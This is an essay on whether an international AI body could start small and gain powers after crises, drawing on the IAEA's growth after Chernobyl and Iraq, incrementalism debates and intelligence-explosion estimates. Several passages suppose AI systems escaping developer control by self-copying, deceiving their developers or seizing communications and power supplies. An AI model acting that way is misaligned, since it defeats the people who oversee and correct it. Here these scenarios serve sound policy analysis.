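# AI catastrophes too fast, large or irreversible for institutions to grow in response

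## How international bodies gain powers after crises

International organisations have only the powers that states give them. A founding treaty or statute sets out an organisation's mandate, which is what the law allows and requires it to do. Governments seldom widen a mandate in calm periods, because doing so takes away some of their own freedom of action. Many of the big extensions have come after wars, accidents and scandals. Crisis-driven growth is the expansion of a body's mandate, budget or powers in response to such an event.

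This pattern has become important to the debate over artificial intelligence (AI). No international body can currently inspect or halt the development of the most capable AI systems, and states' agreements on the subject are overwhelmingly non-binding. Some people who want to change this would start with a modest AI body and let it grow after a serious incident, as nuclear institutions did. The objection is that this approach needs a disaster that people can survive, notice, understand and respond to before a worse one arrives, and some AI failures may not allow that. Judging the objection requires a fairly exact understanding of how past crises have led international bodies to gain powers.

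Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, argues that major change in the institutions of global order "requires crisis". The League of Nations followed the First World War, and the United Nations followed the Second. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear power and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, followed the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Chesterman's counterexamples suggest that a crisis is perhaps not strictly necessary, and that a slow one may not be enough. States moved quickly on the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, but have struggled to act on climate change, a slow crisis on which the science is fairly clear.

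### From shock to mandate

Before a disaster there is usually a stalemate, in which specialists know about the risk and someone has drafted a remedy, but one or more governments reject it. The disaster changes what people pay attention to. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a research paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) borrow the term "focusing event" for a rare, highly visible shock that concentrates harm and holds attention long enough to change political leaders' calculations.

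A crisis also makes proposals harder to block, because a government that could once do so unnoticed in committee now has to do it in front of frightened voters and angry neighbouring countries. For a while, ministers, regulators and technical experts can get decisions past the people who would normally hold them up.

Negotiators with only a few weeks to work mostly use a forum, a legal route and a draft that already exist. Crises speed up the use of such things but, as Wilkinson and colleagues put it, "rarely create them from scratch". The opportunity is also brief, because attention drifts, established interests regroup and other crises come along. Response time, the interval between a shock and usable new powers, is therefore important. The IAEA's history includes one very short response time and one long one.

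### Chernobyl: five months to two treaties

For twenty years the IAEA's member states could not agree on a binding treaty about nuclear accidents. *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006), by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and the IAEA, reports that work in the mid-1960s on a multilateral agreement on emergency assistance ended when the agreement was judged unattainable. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 revived the idea. However, governments expected a treaty to take too long, so they settled for non-binding guidelines on mutual assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985.

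On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded, and the contamination crossed borders. Most of the dates that follow come from the International Atomic Energy Agency's report to its members that September, *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). On 21 May the Board of Governors, the IAEA's executive, decided to call a drafting meeting. Experts from 62 states met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August and agreed by consensus on the texts of two treaties, one on notification and one on assistance. The Board commended them to member states on 22 September, and the General Conference, where all members sit, adopted both on 26 September, five months after the explosion. Fischer, in *History of the IAEA*, calls this a speed record for intergovernmental agreements. The notification treaty entered into force on 27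 October 1986, six months after the explosion, and the assistance treaty on 26 February 1987, ten months after it (Watanabe, *Multilateral conventions*).

Governments agreed on the conventions quickly partly because they already had two sets of guidelines, from 1984 and 1985, to work from. Those guidelines were a response to an earlier and much smaller accident, and Chernobyl gave governments a reason to replace them with binding obligations.

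The two conventions gave the IAEA real but modest powers. Under the Convention on Early Notification, a state that has an accident likely to send radioactive material across a border must tell the affected states "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, what happened, when and where. It must then supply the data neighbours need to protect themselves, such as the quantity and composition of the release, the weather and the monitoring results. The IAEA must pass the warning on and keep a contact point open at all hours. Under the second convention, the agency keeps track of experts and equipment that states could lend, transmits requests for help and, if the stricken state asks, coordinates the effort. But each state decides for itself whether it can help and on what terms, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* page.

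Neither treaty let the IAEA inspect or close a dangerous reactor. The same special conference affirmed that each country is responsible for the safety of its own nuclear activities. A convention with international benchmarks for reactor safety came only in 1994, eight years after the accident.

### Iraq: six years to a model text

The second example is safeguards, the inspections and bookkeeping the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. IAEA inspectors visited the sites Iraq declared and found nothing significant missing. Meanwhile, Iraq was enriching undeclared uranium at other sites, which routine inspections were not designed to cover.

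The discovery came after Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the Gulf War. On 3 April 1991 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687, which sent the IAEA to find and dismantle any nuclear weapons work in Iraq. According to Fischer, inspections began on 15 May, inspectors saw Iraqis loading enrichment equipment onto lorries in June, and on 18 July the IAEA's Board declared Iraq in breach of its safeguards agreement, the first such finding since the agency began applying safeguards in 1959. Inside Iraq, inspectors almost immediately gained the power to go anywhere without notice, copy any record and take samples. Few states would have accepted these terms unless they had just lost a war.

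The process was far slower for the rest of the world. Hans Blix, then the IAEA's Director General, told the Board in July 1991 that catching the next hidden programme would require access to information (including intelligence from states' own satellites), an unequivocal right to visit suspect sites at short notice, and the backing of the Security Council. Existing agreements allowed "special inspections" at undeclared places, but in two decades the IAEA had never used the provision for that purpose, because no event had forced anyone to test it.

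The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997) gives the chronology. From 1992 the Board affirmed that safeguards must establish whether a state's declarations were complete as well as correct. The agency's staff presented a reform programme in December 1993. In June 1995 they divided it into measures they could take under existing legal authority and measures that needed new authority. The first group went ahead, and by mid-1997 inspectors had taken baseline environmental samples, which can reveal traces of undeclared work, at eight enrichment plants in five states. The second group went to a committee of 61 states in July 1996. The Board approved the result, the Model Additional Protocol, on 15 May 1997, nearly five years and ten months after the finding against Iraq.

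A state that accepts the protocol must declare much more about its nuclear potential, let the IAEA question whether that declaration is complete, and open many more locations to inspectors. But the Board had approved only a template, so each state had to conclude its own protocol and could decline. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* counts 129 protocols in force in 2017, twenty years after the Board's approval.

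A ready text helped here too. *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* (2010), a summary from Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, attributes the shortness of the final negotiation, about nine months, to the nearly complete draft that IAEA staff brought to it. Working out what that draft should contain took most of the six years, because nobody had one in 1991. The rest of the difference from Chernobyl is probably because governments were asked to let foreign inspectors into places they had not declared, a much bigger concession than promising to notify neighbouring countries after an accident.

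### Starting small on purpose

The IAEA started small. In 1958 India, with Soviet backing, proposed that the agency delay setting up a safeguards division, and the Board voted the idea down by 17 to 6. The first safeguards system, adopted in 1961, covered only reactors producing less than 100 megawatts of heat, mostly research machines. Inspectors normally had to give a week's notice, and the first inspection, in 1962, was of a tiny research reactor in Norway. Two years after adopting the system, the Board extended it to reactors of any size because Canada, the United States and Britain were selling power reactors abroad, not in response to a disaster. When Chernobyl exploded and Iraq's nuclear programme was discovered, the IAEA already had a building in Vienna, staff, lawyers and a seat for every government concerned.

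This history suggests a strategy for AI in which states found a narrow body now, give it tasks they can tolerate, such as collecting incident reports or comparing safety tests, and enlarge it after the first serious incident. A narrow start is more politically feasible. Chesterman writes that when governments discussed AI at the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024, they were unwilling to build ambitious institutions and even less willing to fund them.

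The Chatham House paper is the best current statement of the reasoning, though Wilkinson and colleagues propose building on existing bodies rather than creating a new agency. They say the "best starting point" is the international network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models.

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that officials have heard the warnings but have reasons not to act together. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it gains little from binding itself by treaty. China, in their account, cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained system. Middle powers want access to the technology and fear that strict rules will drive away investment. UN bodies work by consensus, which weakens texts to what the least willing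 member will sign. Governments also have far less money and knowledge than the companies. Wilkinson and colleagues compare an estimated $527 billion in capital spending by the largest cloud companies in 2026 with the €1 billion that the EU set aside to implement and enforce its AI Act. Better summits do not change any of these incentives, but a crisis might, by making inaction worse for governments than coordination.

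The diagnosis may be slightly too rigid, because the calculation showed signs of shifting in mid-2026 without a catastrophe. Chesterman links those signs to worry about cybersecurity after the release of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability.

Wilkinson and colleagues compare three past crises and conclude mainly that preparation matters more than the scale of the disaster, although the kind of shock matters too. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, central banks, finance ministries and the G20 already existed, all the major economies were in trouble at once, and specialists understood how the panic spread. Governments turned an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board and agreed the Basel III rules on bank capital. In the WannaCry attack of May 2017, malicious software locked users out of more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day.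 The attack led Britain to centralise its response to cyber crises, but changed little internationally because no institution had jurisdiction or a prepared mechanism. COVID-19 did far more harm than either crisis but produced hardly any lasting international mechanisms. The World Health Organization was already weak, and governments fought over the origins of the virus and over vaccines.

They therefore want treaties drafted in advance, in modular form, with agreed "red lines" for unacceptable risks. Their precedent is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down a class of refrigerant gases and was drafted years before governments were ready to adopt it. They also want safety institutes to have formal crisis roles and the money to perform them, and each government to define in advance the conditions that trigger its emergency powers. They ask for shutdown mechanisms in AI systems, monitoring,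 and cross-border teams of experts who can diagnose a failure. To guard against a repeat of the COVID quarrels, they propose diplomatic back-channels and joint procedures for establishing who or what caused an incident.

The case for drafting rules before a crisis is strong. Drafting commits nobody to signing, so states can take part now and leave the hardest questions about enforcement and sovereignty for later. People who disagree about which AI risk is worst can support the same preparations. If a crisis comes and states have not planned for it, rules of some kind will probably still follow, written in haste by whoever happens to be involved. Wilkinson and colleagues call their approach "explicitly second-best" and would prefer agreement ahead of time, but they do not expect to get it.

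All of these successes and failures involved survivable shocks, meaning harmful events that left states and institutions able to respond and repair the damage. About thirty people died in the first months after Chernobyl, and Soviet authorities evacuated some 116,000 in 1986, but sixty-two governments could still send experts to Vienna that July. Iraq had no nuclear bomb when the inspectors arrived, though Rolf Ekeus, who led the UN's weapons commission there, estimated that it could have had enough material for one in as little as 12 to 18 months. The inspectors had come only because Iraq had started and lost a war over something else. Central banks kept working through the bank failures of 2008. A lone researcher stopped the spread of WannaCry by registering a domain name. Even COVID-19, which killed millions, left health ministers able to meet and adopt an agreement, though a weak one.

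Wilkinson and colleagues count the loss of control over an AI system, meaning that people can no longer steer, constrain or stop it, among the crises that might make cooperation possible. Their plan for the day after such an event works only if ministers can still meet and the system can still be switched off.

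## The argument that some AI failures leave no second chance

The case against founding a modest AI body and letting it grow after a disaster has five steps.

1. An international body that starts with a narrow mandate gets most of its later powers through crisis-driven growth.
2. A crisis leads to adequate powers only if people survive it, notice it and identify its cause correctly, have enough time to act before something worse happens, and draw a lesson from it that also fits the later danger.
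3. Some plausible AI failures break at least one of these conditions.
4. Nobody can know beforehand that a failure of this kind will not come first.
5. Therefore, a body that depends on later growth to become adequate may never become adequate.

Short names for the conditions in step 2 will help: survival, recognition, time and resemblance. A crisis has to meet all of them.

A decisive failure is a single event or short sequence of events after which people can no longer correct the outcome. It breaks the survival condition even if it doesn't kill everyone. Suppose an AI system took control of communications and power supplies and nobody could remove it. Governments might still exist, and ministers might even manage to meet, but they could not carry out their decisions.

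Recognition failed for years in Iraq, and an AI incident could be at least as hard to interpret. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) gives the example of a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but then fails to improve itself, so nobody can tell how dangerous the situation is. Governments might also agree that something had gone badly wrong but disagree about whether to blame the AI system, its users or a foreign state.

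Whether governments have enough time to respond depends on whether they can agree before something worse happens. They took five months to agree after Chernobyl and nearly six years after Iraq. If AI systems took over AI research and progress accelerated rapidly (an "intelligence explosion"), several generations of new systems could arrive before governments finished negotiating about the first.

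A warning shot is a survivable event that reveals the danger of a much worse event of the same kind. The condition that both be of the same kind is the easiest to overlook, and many alarming events don't meet it. After a large AI-assisted cyberattack, governments would probably spend more on cyber defence and pursue the attackers. Those reactions are sensible, but they would do little about an AI system that deceives its own developers. An institution could grow a great deal after such an attack and still lack the powers needed to deal with a deceptive system.

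Step 4 leaves open which kind of event will come first, but the two orders need not be equally likely. In a toy model, suppose that useful crises, meaning those that meet the survival, recognition and resemblance conditions, happen at an average rate of *a* per year, and that decisive failures happen independently at an average rate of *b* per year. After the first useful crisis, the body needs *T* years to get powers that would prevent a decisive failure. The chance that it gets them in time is then a/(a + b) × e^(−bT). The fraction is the chance that a useful crisis comes first, and the exponential is the chance that no decisive failure happens while governments negotiate.

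Suppose a useful crisis occurs every five years on average and a decisive failure once a century. If governments respond as fast as they did after Chernobyl, the body is too late about 5 per cent of the time. If they take six years, it is too late about 10 per cent of the time. The crisis and failure rates are invented, and for AI they probably would not stay constant, since more capable systems could do more damage. But the example shows that "may never become adequate" can describe a fairly small probability, and that a slow response can double it. Whether 5 or 10 per cent is tolerable depends on what happens in the bad cases, and here the outcome is irreversible, meaning that the survivors could not undo it by any means they had.

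Step 1 is a tendency with exceptions. The IAEA, for example, extended safeguards to large reactors without a disaster first. An AI body could conceivably become adequate in the same way, but advocates of starting small can hardly count on this, because they propose starting small precisely because governments refuse to agree to more in calm periods.

### Useless or insufficient

People draw two conclusions from these steps. The stronger is that gradual growth is useless and a modest body is not worth founding. The weaker is that gradual growth is not enough for some risks, which require legal authority and working technical means that exist before an incident calls for them.

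The five steps support only the weak form. Step 3 concerns some AI failures, and a modest body could still deal with the rest and improve the odds for the dangerous ones. Collecting incident reports makes recognition more likely, which raises *a* in the toy calculation. Permanent staff with a draft prepared in advance can shorten the response time, which lowers *T*. A modest body can do much less about survival.

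The strong form of the argument needs another premise. One candidate is that the decisive failure is so close that no institution could grow in time. Another is that a weak institution does harm because governments treat its existence as proof that they have dealt with the problem. Mengesha worries about a version of this, in which organisations file emergency plans and mistake the filing for preparation. The danger is real, but the nuclear history gives the premise little support, since the voluntary guidelines of the mid-1980s made binding treaties easier to agree after Chernobyl.

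Even the weak form of the argument is demanding. Drafting a treaty in advance, as Wilkinson and colleagues propose, saves months of negotiation, but the draft gives nobody the authority to act until governments adopt it. A draft may be enough if a failure leaves weeks or months to respond. If it leaves only hours, the treaty will help only if governments have already adopted it and somebody has the equipment and orders to act.

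### Why nobody learns from an existential disaster

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the underlying reasoning in *Existential Risks* (2002). He sorts risks by how many people they affect and by whether they are endurable or terminal. People can recover from or cope with an endurable disaster, while a terminal one destroys its victims or cripples them permanently. An existential risk is global and terminal. It would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

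Bostrom traces humanity's habits for dealing with danger to hazards such as wild animals, car accidents, epidemics, world wars and Chernobyl, which people have faced often enough to learn by trial and error. He argues that a reactive approach, in which people see what happens, limit the damage and learn, is unworkable for existential risks because "there is no opportunity to learn from errors." The alternative is to anticipate new threats and accept the moral and economic burdens of acting early.

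Chernobyl's place on that list matters for AI institutions because the best precedent for starting small comes from a kind of disaster where Bostrom agrees that reacting works.

The argument rests mostly on the survival condition, but also touches on resemblance. Bostrom observes in a footnote that small meteor impacts help scientists estimate how likely a species-destroying one is, but that most serious existential risks have no such milder precedent.

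Survival also distorts the historical evidence. Bostrom warns against concluding from humanity's long history that humanity is hard to destroy. Even if life died out early on most Earth-like planets, any observers would be living on one of the exceptions. Similarly, the record of institutions growing after crises is good evidence of how they behave after survivable shocks, but almost no evidence of how often the first big shock is decisive. Some smaller groups have suffered decisive shocks. Bostrom counts genocide as a terminal disaster for the people who suffer it. Only outsiders can use whatever lessons follow, and a global disaster would leave no outsiders.

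Bostrom also noted that democracies find it hard to act decisively before a visible demonstration of what is at stake, but that waiting for one is no option "because it might itself be the end". His example was self-replicating nanotechnology. He proposed that states try to bring every country into a monitored agreement and, as a last resort, be ready to use force against a country that refused. Governments may not grant such powers in advance even when the need for them has been shown. Bostrom acknowledged that people predicted the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, and it happened anyway.

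There is a gap between this and the five steps. Bostrom shows that nobody can learn from an existential disaster after it has happened. That does not rule out learning from smaller disasters beforehand, which the strategy of starting small depends on. The argument against that strategy therefore needs a reason to think that smaller disasters might not come first, or that people might miss them or draw the wrong lesson from them. The footnote about precedents is a start, but it is not specific to AI.

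In *Thinking with Whitehead about Existential Risk*, James Burton of Goldsmiths, University of London, accepts that existential risks deserve serious attention but objects to drawing a firm line between terminal and non-terminal disasters. Burton thinks this line encourages people to treat a catastrophe as an isolated event that either happens or does not. Most catastrophes, including asteroid impacts, have a build-up during which people might intervene.

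This is a fair criticism of step 3. An AI failure that looks like one sudden event in a thought experiment might in reality follow years of smaller failures, any of which could get a government's attention. But a gradual build-up can also hide a disaster. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms add up without any single decisive event, so governments might never recognize the emergency, even with plenty of time to respond.

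### From existential risk to institutional learning

The philosopher Toby Ord developed the institutional side of the argument in *The Precipice* (2020). He points out that people built their institutions around small and medium-sized risks, where they could fail and try again, and that protecting humanity from existential risk means succeeding without ever having failed at it before.

Three of OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, brought the idea into AI policy in May 2023 with a statement, *Governance of superintelligence*. They wrote that the world could not simply react to the risk, because it might be existential. They expected that the most capable AI projects would eventually need oversight from a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with the authority to inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment.

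The comparison is slightly awkward because the IAEA gained its broader inspection tools reactively, which the argument rules out for AI. Anyone who accepts the argument and wants an IAEA for AI must mean an agency that starts with roughly the powers of the later IAEA, or more.

Mengesha applies the argument most directly to how institutions learn. The paper examines the safety policies in which leading AI companies state which capabilities they consider dangerous and what safeguards these would trigger. The policies concentrate on prevention and leave unclear how companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments would work together if prevention failed. These organisations might therefore have the crucial conversations for the first time during a crisis.

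Other dangerous fields have solved parts of this problem. The IAEA has a standard vocabulary for classifying nuclear incidents, so officials do not have to argue about terms during an emergency. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain outbreaks within fixed times. According to Mengesha, previous regimes developed this capacity largely through practice, but for AI the combination of greater potential severity and shorter response times makes learning by doing "undesirable or infeasible". Coordination would therefore have to exist before the disasters that normally prompt it. AI harms also fit less neatly into categories than reactor accidents or outbreaks do, and there may not be decades to build trust.

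The claim that learning from AI disasters is "infeasible" differs from the claim that it is "undesirable". Such learning is infeasible if the first serious failure is decisive or the next one comes too quickly, and undesirable if institutions could learn this way but far too many people would die. Someone who thinks that every AI disaster would be survivable can reject the claim of infeasibility and still want stronger institutions beforehand, just as a hospital installs sprinklers before there is a fire. Mengesha asserts that the time available to respond is shrinking but doesn't measure it, so the paper better supports the claim that such learning is undesirable.

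Mengesha also makes a discouraging point about step 4, citing experiments by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg in which groups could avoid a catastrophe by contributing enough money. When the players did not know where the catastrophic threshold lay, cooperation collapsed, even though they understood the stakes and would have preferred to cooperate. Each player expected the others to give less, and so gave less too. If governments behave the same way, uncertainty about AI disasters justifies precautions but also makes them harder to obtain.

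Mengesha recommends starting small, with a registry in which companies and public bodies would file plans stating what they would do in specified emergencies. It would begin within single countries, between pairs of allies or in particular sectors, because global agreement is unrealistic for now and an imperfect arrangement that starts early is better than a perfect one that starts late. This is consistent with the five steps, since the registry would grow through drills and accumulated trust instead of waiting for a disaster. However, participants would mainly learn what the others intended to do. If a failure requires someone to shut down a system in another country, knowing that country's plans helps but does not provide the authority to act.

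### Small steps and their critics

Political scientists were arguing about whether governments can safely learn from their mistakes long before anyone proposed an AI agency. Charles Lindblom of Yale University wrote the classic defence of making policy in small steps, *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). He imagines an official in charge of inflation policy. A perfectly systematic official would rank every value at stake, list every possible policy, including strict central control and the abolition of all prices and markets, and work out which one achieved the most. This would take a huge amount of research. A more realistic official would set a simple goal, such as keeping prices level, and ignore most other values for the moment.

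The realistic official usually chooses policies that differ only slightly from current ones, and can always revise them later. *Assessing incrementalism* explains that Lindblom thought this works tolerably well because every important interest has a watchdog. If a policy neglects an interest, its watchdog complains and the next version takes that interest into account.

The method includes the recognition condition, in the form of the watchdogs, and takes survival for granted. Lindblom allowed for exceptions. In a 1979 passage reproduced in *Skilled Muddling* (2024), he wrote that doing better on complex problems usually means "practicing incrementalism more skillfully and turning away from it only rarely". The argument about AI can be read as a claim that AI presents one of these rare cases.

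Bendor's *Incrementalism* (2015) reports that the approach has since faded as a distinct school, while its components, such as local search and repeated adaptation, flourish in computer science and operations research. That makes sense, since a bad guess in a computer search usually wastes a little processing time and the program can try again.

In *Muddling Through: "Science" or Inertia?* (1964), Yehezkel Dror replied to Lindblom that small adjustments are enough only when existing policies are broadly satisfactory and both the problems and the means of dealing with them stay much the same from one round to the next. This is equivalent to the resemblance condition. AI fits it poorly, because an agency might spend two years learning to test one type of system and find that companies have moved on to another.

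Robert Goodin and Ilmar Waldner added a more technical objection in *Thinking Big, Thinking Small, and Not Thinking At All* (1979). Some policies have thresholds, so small steps produce no visible effect until one more produces a large one. Others have delayed effects, which appear only after officials have committed themselves to a course. Either way, someone who moves cautiously and watches the results sees reassuring ones until the large or delayed effect appears. Ten harmless releases of AI models would be weak evidence about an eleventh that crossed a capability threshold. Thresholds therefore undermine resemblance, while delays undermine recognition and time. Survival is also in doubt if people cannot step back across the threshold.

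The most forceful defence of trial and error is Aaron Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988). Wildavsky argued that societies discover safety by trying things, making mistakes and correcting them. He called the opposite policy, under which people may not act until they know the outcome, "trial without error". Such a policy would prevent people from doing anything, and hazards that new methods might have reduced would go on killing people. On this view, an authority strong enough to stop AI development before anything had gone wrong might also stop better medicines or better defences against hackers, and nobody would count the resulting deaths.

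Bostrom shares some of Wildavsky's concern about the benefits lost through precaution. He thought it desirable to get superintelligence early because it could help with other dangers, such as nanotechnology. Wildavsky's reasoning is strongest where many more trials will follow, since the gains from later trials can outweigh the losses from earlier ones. It fails if one trial could end the series, because there might then be no later gains. His objection is still a good reason to limit powers granted in advance to the few projects that could cause a decisive failure, and to leave ordinary uses of AI alone.

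Some organisations have to manage without learning from major errors. Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini described them in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), part of a research programme at the University of California, Berkeley. Organisation theorists had assumed that groups learn by trial and error, so groups for which "the first error was the last trial" were a puzzle, according to *Organizing for Reliability*. The researchers studied American nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and air traffic control, among others. These organisations were complex, worked under time pressure and changed their lines of authority between normal, busy and emergency periods. At their best they were nearly free of errors. Some AI researchers similarly say that alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend, must succeed on the first critical try.

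The Berkeley findings show that an institution can become very careful without suffering a catastrophe of its own. But the comparison with AI is weak. A collision on a flight deck may kill the people involved, but the rest of the navy survives to investigate it. Carrier crews and air traffic controllers also repeat the same well-understood jobs thousands of times, while an inspector of new AI systems would be doing an unfamiliar job on a changing technology.

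### Caution first, learning afterwards

Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse, who had both worked for Lindblom at Yale, began *Averting Catastrophe* (1988) expecting trial and error to fail for dangerous technologies, because errors could affect the whole planet, do irreversible damage and stay hidden for decades. Persuasive evidence that the pesticide DDT was harmful, for example, took some twenty-five years to accumulate. They then looked at how the United States had dealt with toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering, damage to the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect, and were surprised to find a fairly intelligent process.

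The early history of pesticides illustrates Lindblom's idea that interest groups act as watchdogs. Soon after farmers began using inorganic pesticides in the 1870s, beekeepers noticed that their bees were dying. By the 1890s, agricultural experts were telling farmers to spray only after their trees had finished blossoming. In late 1925 and early 1926, after a family fell ill from arsenic on imported American apples, British newspapers printed nearly a thousand articles, editorials and cartoons on the subject. Britain threatened an embargo, and American exporters reduced the residues. The beekeepers had an interest to protect, the damage was visible, and no mistake was big enough to prevent a correction.

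Morone and Woodhouse derive two requirements for ordinary trial and error from such cases: the effects of errors must be "bearably mild", and intelligible feedback must arrive reasonably soon. The first is a somewhat stricter version of the survival condition. The second covers the recognition condition and much of the time and resemblance conditions. Morone and Woodhouse, who were sympathetic to incrementalism, had therefore largely set out step 2 of the argument about AI by 1988.

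They advised regulators to "artificially create conditions that make serial adjustments possible", which means first making errors survivable and then learning from them. They did not conclude that governments should replace trial and error with exhaustive analysis, since analysis needs reliable information about consequences, which officials lack when a technology is new.

Genetic engineering is the clearest example. In the mid-1970s scientists feared that bacteria carrying DNA from other species might escape from laboratories and cause epidemics. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) prohibited six classes of experiment. For the rest, the NIH required physical containment in the laboratory and biological containment, which meant using organisms that were unlikely to establish themselves outside. Researchers then tested worst-case scenarios. When the results were reassuring, the NIH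 gradually relaxed the rules, eventually dropping all the prohibitions and most of the containment requirements.

Nuclear regulators also began with containment, relying on a building strong enough to hold whatever a damaged reactor released. By 1966 reactors had become so large that engineers could no longer guarantee the building would hold. Regulators then focused on preventing the core from melting, through backup cooling systems and wide safety margins, and tightened their rules over the years. Morone and Woodhouse attribute the contrast to the hazards themselves, since biologists could contain and test the risks of genetic engineering much more easily than engineers could contain or test a reactor meltdown.

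The biologists began with strict rules and loosened them later, whereas the IAEA did the reverse. If the first error might leave no second chance, only the biologists' order makes sense. But it requires restrictions when there is least evidence of harm. The National Institutes of Health were also dealing with researchers in one country, whereas an AI body would need rival governments to accept restrictions on an industry they all want to lead.

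That is difficult, though Morone and Woodhouse were too pessimistic about a comparable case. They thought international action to protect the ozone layer was improbable, but governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, around the time their book was going to press. However, their evidence covers only accidental harm from civilian technologies in the United States, so it offers little guidance on what happens when states see a military advantage in taking the risk. They also admit that luck explains part of the good record and that some consequences may not have appeared yet.

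Morone and Woodhouse also acknowledge that the hardest problems are those in which an error could be catastrophic and useful feedback will not arrive in time. Officials cannot experiment, and they lack the information to solve the problem by analysis. Their best suggestion is rehearsal. Pilots and air traffic controllers practise emergencies in simulators, where they can make mistakes that would be fatal in real life and try again, and senior officials could do something similar. Rehearsals help with emergencies that someone has anticipated, if those emergencies last long enough for people to use what they practised.

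## When AI progress outruns the response of institutions

The time governments have to respond to an AI incident is better measured by how much AI changes during the delay than by calendar time.

If *T* is again the time governments take to respond, and AI progress is *c* times as fast as in some earlier period, then the progress made during the response equals *c* × *T* years of progress at the old pace. The two response times below are roughly those after Chernobyl and Iraq.

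| Speed-up (*c*) | Progress during a five-month response | Progress during a six-year response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 months | 6 years |
| 2 | 10 months | 12 years |
| 3 | 15 months | 18 years |
| 10 | 4 years 2 months | 60 years |

If AI progress sped up tenfold, governments that responded to an accident as fast as they did after Chernobyl would still be writing rules for a technology that had advanced since the accident by about four years of progress at the earlier pace. Four years is roughly the time between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the end of 2026.

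Whether this is too fast depends on how far the first shock is from the danger that the new powers are meant to prevent. Suppose an incident involves a system two years of progress, at the old pace, short of one that could cause a decisive failure. A five-month response is quick enough at *c* = 2, when governments have a year, but too slow at *c* = 10, when they have about ten weeks. Nobody knows the real distance, and it surely differs between dangers.

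The formula also treats *c* as constant, but *c* can change during a response. If progress runs at twice the old pace for three months and ten times the old pace for the next two, a five-month response spans 26 months of progress at the old pace. If the risk of a decisive failure grows with capability rather than with time, the toy model in the previous section should use *c* × *T* in place of *T*.

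### How AI research could speed itself up

People who take a tenfold speed-up in AI progress seriously, even in an industry that already spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year, usually argue that AI systems could do the research that improves AI systems. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits this feedback loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models.

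This kind of feedback loop does not necessarily accelerate, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Suppose AI systems do all the research, computing power stays fixed, and software that is twice as good provides twice as much labour. Let *r* be the number of times software quality doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

If *r* is 1, each doubling of software quality takes twice as much effort as the last, but the workforce is also twice as productive, so the doubling takes the same time and progress stays exponential at a steady rate. If *r* is 2, the next doubling takes about 1.4 times as much effort and about 30 per cent less time. Ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times better, then take 3.3 times as long as the first one. If *r* is 0.5, the next doubling takes four times the effort and twice the time, so progress slows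 down even though AI is still improving AI. Each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before, and an intelligence explosion can happen only if *r* stays above 1 for a while.

Computing power could limit how much automated researchers speed up AI progress, because they have to test their ideas on scarce chips. A million of them would be much less useful if they had to queue for the same machines. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. In that model, quadrupling the labour alone only doubles the rate of discovery. On a stricter view, extra labour achieves almost nothing once researchers are running as many experiments as their chips allow.

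AI could improve chip technology and chip production as well as software, and Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe a separate feedback loop for each in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). People worry most that institutions would respond too slowly to the software loop, because it needs no new factories and outsiders would see little of it while it was happening.

### Davidson and Houlden's estimate

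Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025), at the research organisation Forethought, tried to estimate how large a software-only explosion would be. They start from the point when AI can fully automate AI research, and hold hardware fixed from then on. The result depends on three uncertain quantities.

The first is how much software progress speeds up when a company puts these automated researchers to work. They used a range of 2 to 32 times, with 8 in the middle. For *r* they used 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. Software cannot become more efficient for ever, so they also set a ceiling between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the starting point. Returns shrink as software approaches the ceiling. They then drew many random combinations of the three quantities and ran the model on each.

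Their overall guess was that, once AI research is fully automated, the explosion would have a 60 per cent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and a 20 per cent chance of compressing more than ten. These outcomes correspond to an average *c* above 3 and above 10 for a year.

The model shows what the disagreement is about but cannot settle it. At *r* = 1.2, each doubling takes only about 11 per cent less time than the last, and a slightly more pessimistic guess would have progress slowing down instead of speeding up. Nearly three-fifths of the range for *r*, on a logarithmic scale, lies above 1, so the assumptions lean towards acceleration. The ceiling is the least certain part. Davidson has called the estimates of it especially speculative and has accepted that it is fair to criticise their range as too narrow.

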